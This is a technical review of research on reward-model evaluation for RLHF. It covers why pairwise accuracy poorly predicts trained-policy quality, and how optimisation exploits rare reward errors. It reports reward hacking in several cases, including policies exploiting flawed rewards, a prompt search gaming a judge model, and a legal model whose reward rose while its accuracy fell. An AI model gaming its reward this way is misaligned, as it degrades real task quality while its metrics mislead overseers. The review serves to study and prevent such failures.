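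Across all 17 runs, the correlation between test score and trained policy is 0.72, but this depends on the three bad reward models. Without them, the correlation is −0.72. The same 14 test scores have a correlation of 0.65 with the best-of-16 results. A developer who used the test to choose among these 14 reward models would have done well with best-of-N and badly with PPO.

Other tests would have misled the developer in the same way. The three Llama-based reward models also took the top three places on the first RewardBench, on RM-Bench and on the program-checked part of Preference Proxy Evaluations. Malik and colleagues conclude that good accuracy is necessary for successful training but "not sufficient". They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the finished model.

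These runs used one starting model and only reward models with the same tokenizer as the policy. Malik and colleagues also tried several training settings for each reward model and report the best checkpoint from those runs. That is reasonable for a team that can measure true quality during training, but it hides how soon each policy began to decline. The nine reward models in the first row may differ in how soon that happened. The repaired reward models of Bukharin and colleagues did, even though the repair had hardly changed their RewardBench scores.

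A best-of-N trial also cannot replace a training run. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared reward models trained with different loss functions. Three of the models gave similar results in best-of-N, but the policies trained with PPO on two of those three quickly got worse.

### The same reward models with four policies

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison of this kind in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, repeating each combination three times, for a total of 156 runs. They used RLOO, a policy-gradient method that needs less compute than PPO. In place of the true reward, they used another reward model, ArmoRM, both to evaluate the policies and to determine the better answer in each test pair, so accuracy here means agreement with ArmoRM.

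They measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 and on a sample of the prompts used in training. They also tried an adjusted accuracy, which overlooks an error if the reward model scores every rejected answer below its average for the policy's own answers. The reasoning is that training seldom makes such low-scoring answers more common. The results in their appendix give these rank correlations between accuracy and the policy's improvement:

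| Measure | Llama 3B | Llama 1B | OLMo 1B | Qwen 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | −0.24 | −0.40 | −0.89 | 0.18 |
| Accuracy on training prompts | 0.13 | −0.12 | −0.21 | 0.34 |
| Adjusted accuracy on training prompts | 0.29 | 0.39 | −0.19 | 0.34 |

Scores on the training prompts were better predictors than scores on RewardBench 2 for all four policies, and the adjustment improved prediction further for the Llama models. But none of the correlations is strong enough to rely on. With only 13 reward models, chance can easily produce correlations up to about 0.5 in either direction, so the only one that clearly differs from zero is −0.89, which has the wrong sign.

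For the first three policies, choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy on RewardBench 2 would have lost 24% to 28% of the largest available improvement. Choosing by plain accuracy on the training prompts would have lost 16% to 26%. For Qwen, the losses would have been only 6% and 3%, respectively, because most of the reward models worked about equally well.

Of the 13 reward models, the small InternLM2-1.8B improved OLMo the most, but it left Llama 1B and Qwen far worse than they were before training. Its accuracy on the training prompts was 82.8% in every case, because plain accuracy does not depend on the policy. A test that gives a reward model the same score for every policy could not have predicted both outcomes.

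These runs don't show the penalty that Malik and colleagues found for pairing a policy with a reward model built on a different base model. For Llama 3B, a Gemma-based reward model gave the second-largest improvement, and Skywork's Llama-based one gave the second-smallest. The mismatch may matter only in some set-ups, or it may affect results on maths and coding evaluations but not the scores of a reward model like ArmoRM.

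The choice of judge can also change the conclusion. When Shang and colleagues repeated the Llama 1B experiment with a Skywork reward model in place of ArmoRM, the rank correlation for plain accuracy on the training prompts rose from −0.12 to 0.76. Five of the 13 reward models belong to the same series as the new judge. Those five produced the five largest improvements and had five of the six highest accuracies. A bias they share with the judge would raise both their accuracies and their measured improvements, so the 0.76 may partly reflect how closely each reward model resembles the judge. The same problem affects every study that uses one reward model to stand in for human preferences, including the one by Wen and colleagues.

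### Policies judged by human voters

Frick and colleagues avoided that problem by having people compare the trained models. Nine reward models each scored 16 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For every prompt, each reward model's highest-scoring answer became the preferred answer, and an answer from a random place in its ranking became the rejected one. They used DPO to train one copy of the language model on each of the nine sets of pairs. They then put the copies on Chatbot Arena under neutral names, together with three unmodified Llama models, and collected 12,190 votes in six days.

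DPO differs from both best-of-N and policy-gradient training. It trains the policy on a fixed set of answers that the original model wrote, and the reward model never scores the new answers that the policy comes to prefer. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves less room for overoptimisation than PPO does.

The differences between the policies were modest. The best one, trained with Athene-RM-70B, reached an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1178 for the original model. On Chatbot Arena's Elo scale, a 38-point lead means winning about 55% of votes. Four of the nine policies scored below the original model, though by less than the margin of error.

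The simplest measure, pairwise accuracy on the human-vote part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, best predicted the policies' results, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave most weight to the categories in which each reward model did worst, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category. Whether a reward model ranked the 20 chatbots in the test set in the right order overall barely predicted the results. A reward model can get that order right from average differences between chatbots and still misjudge many individual pairs.

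Accuracy on the program-checked pairs predicted the votes less well, and maths was the most informative subject. When the researchers adjusted the votes for answer style, this link stayed the same, but the link between the votes and accuracy on the human-vote pairs weakened slightly. Accuracy on the human-vote pairs was therefore probably predicting, in part, voters' preference for a certain style.

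Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. This is weaker evidence against RewardBench than it seems, because Frick and colleagues picked the reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores. Small differences among high-scoring models may be mostly noise, even if the test separates good reward models from bad ones.

The 0.77 is also uncertain, because with nine reward models the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers compared many measures and subjects, so the best of them probably looks better than it is. Their test also had an advantage that most lack, because votes on the same website supplied the test pairs, 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts and the final verdict.

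### Which pairs predict best

Testing on prompts like those the policy will receive is the most promising choice. This improved the prediction for every policy in the experiments by Shang and colleagues. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found a larger difference with 17 reward models and GRPO, another policy-gradient method. Scores on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained policies. Scores on the paper's own test of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. Ma, Gao and colleagues likewise report that their test of personal preferences tracks both best-of-N and PPO results better than general tests do. In both cases the researchers designed the test for the intended use, so the results support testing for a particular purpose more than using either test as a general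 guide.

When Wen and colleagues replaced more and more of the test prompts with rewordings that kept the meaning, the correlation between test accuracy and PPO results steadily weakened. The correlation with best-of-N results was less affected. For best-of-N, accuracy on maths pairs was the best predictor of results on maths prompts, with a correlation of 0.61, while no other subject exceeded 0.34. Under PPO, accuracy on maths pairs was the worst of the five predictors for maths prompts, at 0.15. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence each other during PPO. If so, developers should match their test prompts to the whole mixture of training prompts, not only to the subject they care about most.

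Adding answers to each prompt improves the prediction a little. When Wen and colleagues went from two answers per prompt to five, the correlation for accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Other ways of comparing the two rankings of five answers raised it to at most 0.69. For a fixed total number of answers, adding answers per prompt was generally better than adding prompts. But ranking five answers takes more human comparisons than ranking two. With a fixed number of comparisons, extra answers per prompt still helped for best-of-N, though the gains shrank quickly, and made no significant difference for PPO.

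It also seems sensible to take the test answers from the policy that the reward model will train, but the evidence for this is mixed. Wen and colleagues compared RewardBench's original answers, which come from many models, with answers from a single model:

| Source of test answers | Correlation with best-of-N | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench's original mixture | 0.75 | 0.61 |
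| The policy itself (Llama 3 8B) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Three other models, one at a time | 0.68–0.70 | 0.53–0.60 |

The policy's own answers gave the highest figure for PPO and the lowest for best-of-N. The margins of error are about 0.04, so the small advantage for PPO could be due to chance. Shang and colleagues instead use the policy's answers in their adjusted accuracy to determine which scores are above average for that policy, and this may be the better use for them.

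The quality of the answers in a pair mattered more than which model wrote them. The most informative pairs had a middling answer and a poor one for best-of-N, and a very good answer and a middling one for PPO. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to PPO moving the policy further towards high-quality answers, which makes it more important that the reward model can rank answers correctly at that level. A test whose rejected answers contain obvious mistakes would not measure that ability. People also find it hardest to agree about answers of high quality, as the comparisons of synthetic speech showed, so the most useful pairs for PPO may be the most expensive to label reliably.

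For generative reward models, a test can also examine the reasons they give. *R-Align* (2026) compares ordinary accuracy with a "fidelity score", which also takes into account whether the model's reasoning agrees with a reference explanation. On the HelpSteer3 preferences, the correlation with the quality of the trained policies was 0.37 for ordinary accuracy and 0.95 for the fidelity score. On the other two benchmarks, the fidelity score's correlations were 0.92 and 0.96. Part of the contrast comes from the narrow range of the ordinary scores, which all lay between 73% and 76%. But developers choosing between good reward models usually face a similarly narrow range, so a measure that separates the models more clearly would be valuable if the result holds for other reward models.

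A more direct approach is to design a test so that its scores predict overoptimisation. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared several designs in this way after finding that scores on existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with the quality of trained policies. They recommend using the degree of overoptimisation as "a useful tool, rather than the end goal" of a benchmark. A reward model that resists overoptimisation may still fail to improve the policy. If it gave nearly the same score to every answer, and training penalised moving away from the starting model, the policy would barely change, so its true quality would neither fall nor improve.

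## Why a reward can pass and still train a bad policy

A pair test checks only the outcomes it includes, while training moves a policy towards the outcomes with the highest reward, which the test may not include. This is one reason test scores predict the results of policy-gradient training poorly. Other reasons involve the size of the gaps between rewards, which a pair test ignores, and the kind of behaviour that people ranked.

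### Rare errors that optimisation finds

The reward model in the earlier example is sound except for one kind of bad answer, which it scores above everything else. Suppose this kind is truly the worst and makes up 0.1% of the answers in the test data. A random pair exposes the error only if exactly one of its two answers is of this kind, which happens with probability 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.2%. The reward model therefore ranks about 99.8% of random pairs correctly and has a 55% chance of ranking all of 300 such pairs correctly, even though a policy that maximizes its score would give the worst kind of answer every time.

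How much harm the error does depends on how hard someone searches for high scores. Let the ordinary answers have true qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the bad kind be worth −10. Best-of-N then gives these results:

| Answers drawn (N) | Chance that the chosen answer is bad | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.76 |
| 9 | 0.9% | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.77 |
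| 100 | 9.5% | −0.06 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −5.96 |

The first few extra draws help because they turn up better ordinary answers. Beyond nine draws, the growing chance of a bad answer outweighs that gain. The average reward score keeps rising, so it doesn't show where more draws start to hurt.

In policy-gradient training, a penalty on Kullback-Leibler (KL) distance, with strength β, limits how far the policy moves from the original model. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a bad answer scores two points more than all the others, which are tied, its share rises from 0.1% to 0.7% when β = 1, to 5% when β = 0.5 and to 96% when β = 0.2. The reward model's test score is the same in all three cases. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example in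 which the bad answer appears 2% of the time and the reward still correlates positively with true quality before training.

Engineers can run into the same problem without training a model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which an automatic search revised the prompt to raise scores from a judge model. One revision raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge scored more highly, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

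### What staying close to the starting policy guarantees

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward can fit its training data well and still produce a policy with high regret. A useful guarantee must account for how far the policy moves from the behaviour on which the reward was accurate.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee of this kind. They assume that the reward used in training (the proxy) has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions of a starting policy. They also assume that the new policy never does anything the starting policy never did. Then

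true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Each gain is the improvement on the starting policy's average return, measured in standard deviations of that reward. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how differently the starting and trained policies distribute their time over states and actions. Suppose r = 0.9 and training raises the proxy return by one standard deviation. If χ² = 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.44)/0.9 = 0.63. If χ² = 10, the lower bound is −0.42, so the trained policy may be worse than the starting one.

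A policy that always chooses an outcome with an original probability of 0.1% has χ² = 999. For this policy, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain exceeds 13.8 standard deviations. Its KL distance is only 6.9, so the usual KL penalty discourages this change much less than a χ² penalty would.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties on five tasks. The table gives the true return, with each penalty at its best strength:

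| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin treatment (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The proxy in the traffic task was average speed. Without a penalty, the policy blocked motorway slip roads, which kept the motorway moving but left the cars on the slip roads stuck. The insulin task shows why it can matter where a policy ends up as well as what it does at each step. Giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in action, but it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. (For a language model that writes a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.)

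These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers could use the true return to find the best strength for each penalty, which an engineer usually can't do. Using the theorem also requires estimating r from human judgments. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the assumption about correlation but trains the policy to perform well under the worst true reward that satisfies it.

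A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then get an arbitrarily high average reward at almost no KL distance from the original policy, yet be no better than it. Suppose the original policy gets a reward above x with probability 1/x². Raising the chance of a reward of 1,000 from one in a million to 1% adds about 10 to the average, at a KL distance of about 0.08. Getting a reward of a million once in 100,000 tries adds the same amount, at a KL distance of about 0.00015.

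The KL penalty works if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward model Starling 7B's scores on 16,000 generated answers looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests light tails. But they concede that independence probably doesn't hold in practice, since errors often depend on the kind of answer. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions on the tails, replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily, keeps the reward from inflating without limit.

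### How far optimisation can go

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure the rise and fall of true quality systematically. Human judgments would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from the labels. The researchers then optimised a language model for the smaller reward models' scores and tracked the large one's. If d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, the true score followed

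best-of-N: d(a − bd)

PPO: d(a − b ln d)

where a and b are constants for each reward model and method. For best-of-N, the curve peaks at d = a/(2b), with a height of a²/(4b). If b halves, the peak is twice as high and comes at four times the KL distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher true scores. A KL penalty made no measurable difference to the true score at a given KL distance from the initial policy, so it acted much like stopping training earlier, although this may depend on the training settings. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs are equally robust, whatever their size and training data. That supports using pair tests, but these reward models shared an architecture and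 a source of labels, and publicly available ones probably differ more in their biases.

A newer study explains how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that in a simple model the best possible improvement grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance that training allows. Once K reaches about ln M, moving further risks overoptimisation without raising the best possible result. More data helps, but slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √ln M only from 2.5 to 3.6.

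The experiments testing this formula used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and best-of-N sampling with N up to 8,192. The peak improvement followed the predicted curve closely, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward models, ln M without the square root fitted about equally well. The experiments did not use human preferences or train any policies, so the formula is a better guide to best-of-N than to PPO.

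True quality does not always rise and then fall. Wahi points out that a reward equal to the true reward plus a constant never causes a decline, because it ranks everything correctly. Quality can also fall from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a language model trained for legal reasoning with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL distance was still below 0.01, so an ordinary limit on it would not have prevented the drop.

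By the end of training, 141 of 320 held-out answers had gone from right to wrong, and only four from wrong to right. The answers were also 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. Developers can retrain the reward model on new human feedback during a run, but according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this only slows overoptimisation, and each round helps less than the one before.

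### A common failure that the tests leave out

A test can miss even a fairly common error. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied such an error with a robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A reward model called Robometer scored the robot's attempts from camera images. Before training, the policy succeeded in 17% of attempts. In another 14%, the ones affected by the error, it pulled the upper drawer further open instead. Most of its other failures made little progress.

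The researchers trained the policy with PPO on different rewards and compared the results with training on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Someone who checked only the success rate would have thought that training on Robometer had worked. The wrong-drawer failures carried over to a physical robot. In 120 trials per reward, policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 24% of the time, compared with 10% for those trained on the simulator's record and 8% for the starting policy.

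Robometer had also passed a pair test. When Luo and colleagues compared the starting policy's successes with its failures, Robometer scored the success higher in 85% of pairs. But when the failure was a wrong-drawer failure, it did so in only 54% of pairs, barely better than chance. Those made up just 17% of all failures, and Robometer was right about 91% of the time on the rest, so the overall figure was still 85%.

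The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty explains why both outcomes became more common. Under light optimisation, any group that scores above the overall average becomes more common. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 across all attempts. As a rough illustration, if every attempt scored its group's average and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. In the training runs, they rose to 27% and 25%.

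A reward model could therefore rank every success above every wrong-drawer failure and still make those failures more common, because it also scores them above attempts that achieve nothing. Comparing a robot that opens the wrong drawer with one that opens none would reveal this problem. Like the comparison between the crash and the parked car, it tests whether activity that ends badly gets more reward than inactivity.

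Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that needs no training:

1. Run the starting policy 120 to 512 times.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all the attempts with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward model if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace.

Which outcomes to compare depends on the task. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube, but the policy chose a cube by its position. It therefore stacked the wrong cube instead of the right one, so the check compared those two outcomes. In one of three arrangements, wrong stacks scored 0.67 and right ones 0.55. The researchers predicted that training would go wrong only in that arrangement, and there it raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. In the other two, wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. The check was right in all nine studies,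 and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training.

Training more gently only slowed the problem, but changing the images worked. After each attempt, the researchers returned every object that the instruction did not name to its original position in the simulator, rendered the frames again and scored them with Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then received no reward, and the training results closely matched those from the simulator's record.

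Luo and colleagues advise developers to train reward models on attempts that apply the right action to the wrong object, and to test how these failures score relative to the policy's other attempts. Both steps require someone to anticipate the failure. The evidence comes from two tasks, but the arithmetic applies to any reward model whose average accuracy comes mainly from easy failures.

### The right order with too little separation

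A reward can also rank every pair correctly and still train a policy very slowly. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, each answer has an adjustable weight that determines its probability. A training step changes the weight in proportion to

probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Here are two rewards for the same policy:

| Answer | How often the policy writes it | Reward A | Reward B |
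|---|---|---|---|
| gibberish | almost never | −1 | −1 |
| poor | 50% | 0 | 0.1 |
| fair | 40% | 0.01 | 0 |
| good | 10% | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| brilliant | almost never | 1 | 1 |

Reward A ranks all ten pairs correctly. Reward B gets one wrong by ranking a poor answer above a fair one. Under A, the policy's average reward is 0.006, so the push towards the good answer is 0.1 × (0.02 − 0.006) = 0.0014. Under B, the average is 0.14 and the push is 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.14) = 0.076, about 54 times as strong. Rescaling would not help, because both rewards already run from −1 to 1 and A uses nearly all of that range for answers the policy hardly ever writes.

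*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with reward variance, the average squared difference between an answer's reward and the policy's average reward. The variance is 0.00004 for A and 0.066 for B. The paper proves that the minimum time for a given improvement scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes that minimum ten times as long.

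In one experiment, ArmoRM served as the true reward. Squeezing its scores together without changing their order produced a perfectly accurate reward with a variance of 0.11. Five ordinary reward models had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 but ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. The perfectly accurate reward still improved a 2.8-billion-parameter language model more slowly than less accurate ones did.

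After one pass through the prompts, the improvement in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with the average of the two. These figures cover only six rewards, and the negative correlation is largely due to the deliberately squeezed reward, so they don't show that accuracy is harmful. With longer training, true quality under the inaccurate rewards levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. High variance also doesn't make up for a wrong ranking. In another experiment, one inaccurate public reward model had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest rise in its own score without a matching rise in true quality.

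Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the same reward model can be a good choice for one language model and a poor one for another. Variance doesn't matter for best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N, which helps explain why pair tests predict its results better than those of policy-gradient training. A developer planning policy-gradient training can estimate the variance with little compute by scoring a sample of the policy's answers.

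### Errors that do no harm, or even help

Shang and colleagues use the same kind of analysis to sort a reward's errors by their effect on training. Their adjusted accuracy doesn't count errors on answers that score below the policy's average. These errors are harmless unless the answer was one of the best.

Errors on answers that the policy almost never writes are also harmless for a while, because an answer's effect on training is proportional to its probability. In the rare-error example, the best policy under the reward always gives the bad answer, but a short training run may never get near that policy. This protection weakens quickly, because the probability below which the proof guarantees safety shrinks exponentially with training time.

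An error can also speed up training. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has 0.8 and 20%, and all the others have −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the push is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 towards the best answer and 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.28 towards the mediocre one. The policy first concentrates on the mediocre answer, and as its average reward approaches 0.8, only a weak push towards the best answer remains. If the mediocre answer is wrongly given −1, only the best answer has a reward above the average, and the policy moves straight to it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long.

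Two kinds of reward error harm training. The first is a high reward for a bad answer, which leads to reward hacking. The second is a middling reward for a bad answer that the policy writes often. The policy can then get stuck on that answer even though the reward ranks the best one higher.

The proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt, but Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on prompts with two requirements, such as starting the answer with a verb. When one requirement was much easier at the start, giving half credit for meeting one could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while giving credit only for meeting both could teach it both. Half credit worked better in some cases. People would rank an answer that meets one requirement above an answer that meets neither. An all-or-nothing reward fails that pair because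 it scores the two answers equally, but it may still train the better policy.

These categories only partly explain why test scores correlate weakly with the performance of trained policies. Giving less weight to test pairs with improbable answers did not consistently improve predictions of that performance, so errors on improbable answers were probably not the main problem in those training runs.

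### Rewards that cannot train a second policy

Many methods learn a reward and train a policy at the same time. People compare clips of the policy's behavior, the reward model learns from the comparisons, and the policy trains on the updated reward. If the policy ends up behaving well, that does not by itself show that the reward is good. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested the finished reward by freezing it and training a new policy on it from scratch.

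McKinney and colleagues used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with preferences generated from a known true reward. They varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. When the original policy trained for longer between rounds, it improved, but the new policies got worse. They suspect that the comparisons then consisted almost entirely of good running, and that the reward model had been trained on too little bad running to guide a new policy, which starts out flailing.

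In a small grid world, the agent should stay in the inner of two rooms, and the original policies rarely left it. The reward model had hardly any data about the outer room, so it sometimes gave squares there a higher reward than any square in the inner room. Some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and got almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models lowered these accidental high rewards, and every new policy then did at least as well as its original. The original policies performed about the same with one reward model or five, so watching them would not have revealed the problem.

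These tasks are simple, and the remedies may not work on larger ones. But if a reward will train a policy from scratch, the test pairs should include clumsy early behaviour as well as the behaviour of a finished policy.

### Means treated as ends

Even with good coverage, a reward can score a step towards a goal as if it were the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she does it for her health, an assistant should look for healthier ice cream, but an assistant that concludes she loves vegetables will cook her more of them.

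An example with three states shows how much damage a small mistake of this kind can do. The agent starts in a waiting state with a reward of 0. From there it can reach a preparation state, which gives a reward of -1 per step, and then the goal, which gives a large reward M. After the goal it returns to the waiting state for a long time. If M is 100 and the average wait is 100 steps, a full cycle takes about 102 steps and gives a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step.

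Suppose a learned reward is correct except that it gives the preparation state 5 instead of −1. A full cycle earns 105 under this reward, or 1.03 per step, but an agent that never stops preparing earns 5 per step. The best policy under the learned reward therefore prepares forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible in this world. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of means with ends has this result if the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough. The problem is most likely where an agent can reach the goal only occasionally but can keep preparing indefinitely.

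Short clips can produce this mistake if people judge them by bootstrapped return, which includes a guess at what will follow. People then favor a clip that ends in preparation because the goal is close, but the standard method attributes their preference to reward inside the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps this way, then with enough data the method learns how promising each state is instead of how rewarding it is.

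A pair of long episodes would expose the error, but more clips of the same kind would not, because the learned reward predicts people's answers to them well. Ten full cycles take about 1,020 steps and have a true return of 990, while 1,020 steps of preparation have a true return of −1,020. The learned reward reverses this order, giving 1,050 to the cycles and 5,100 to the preparation.
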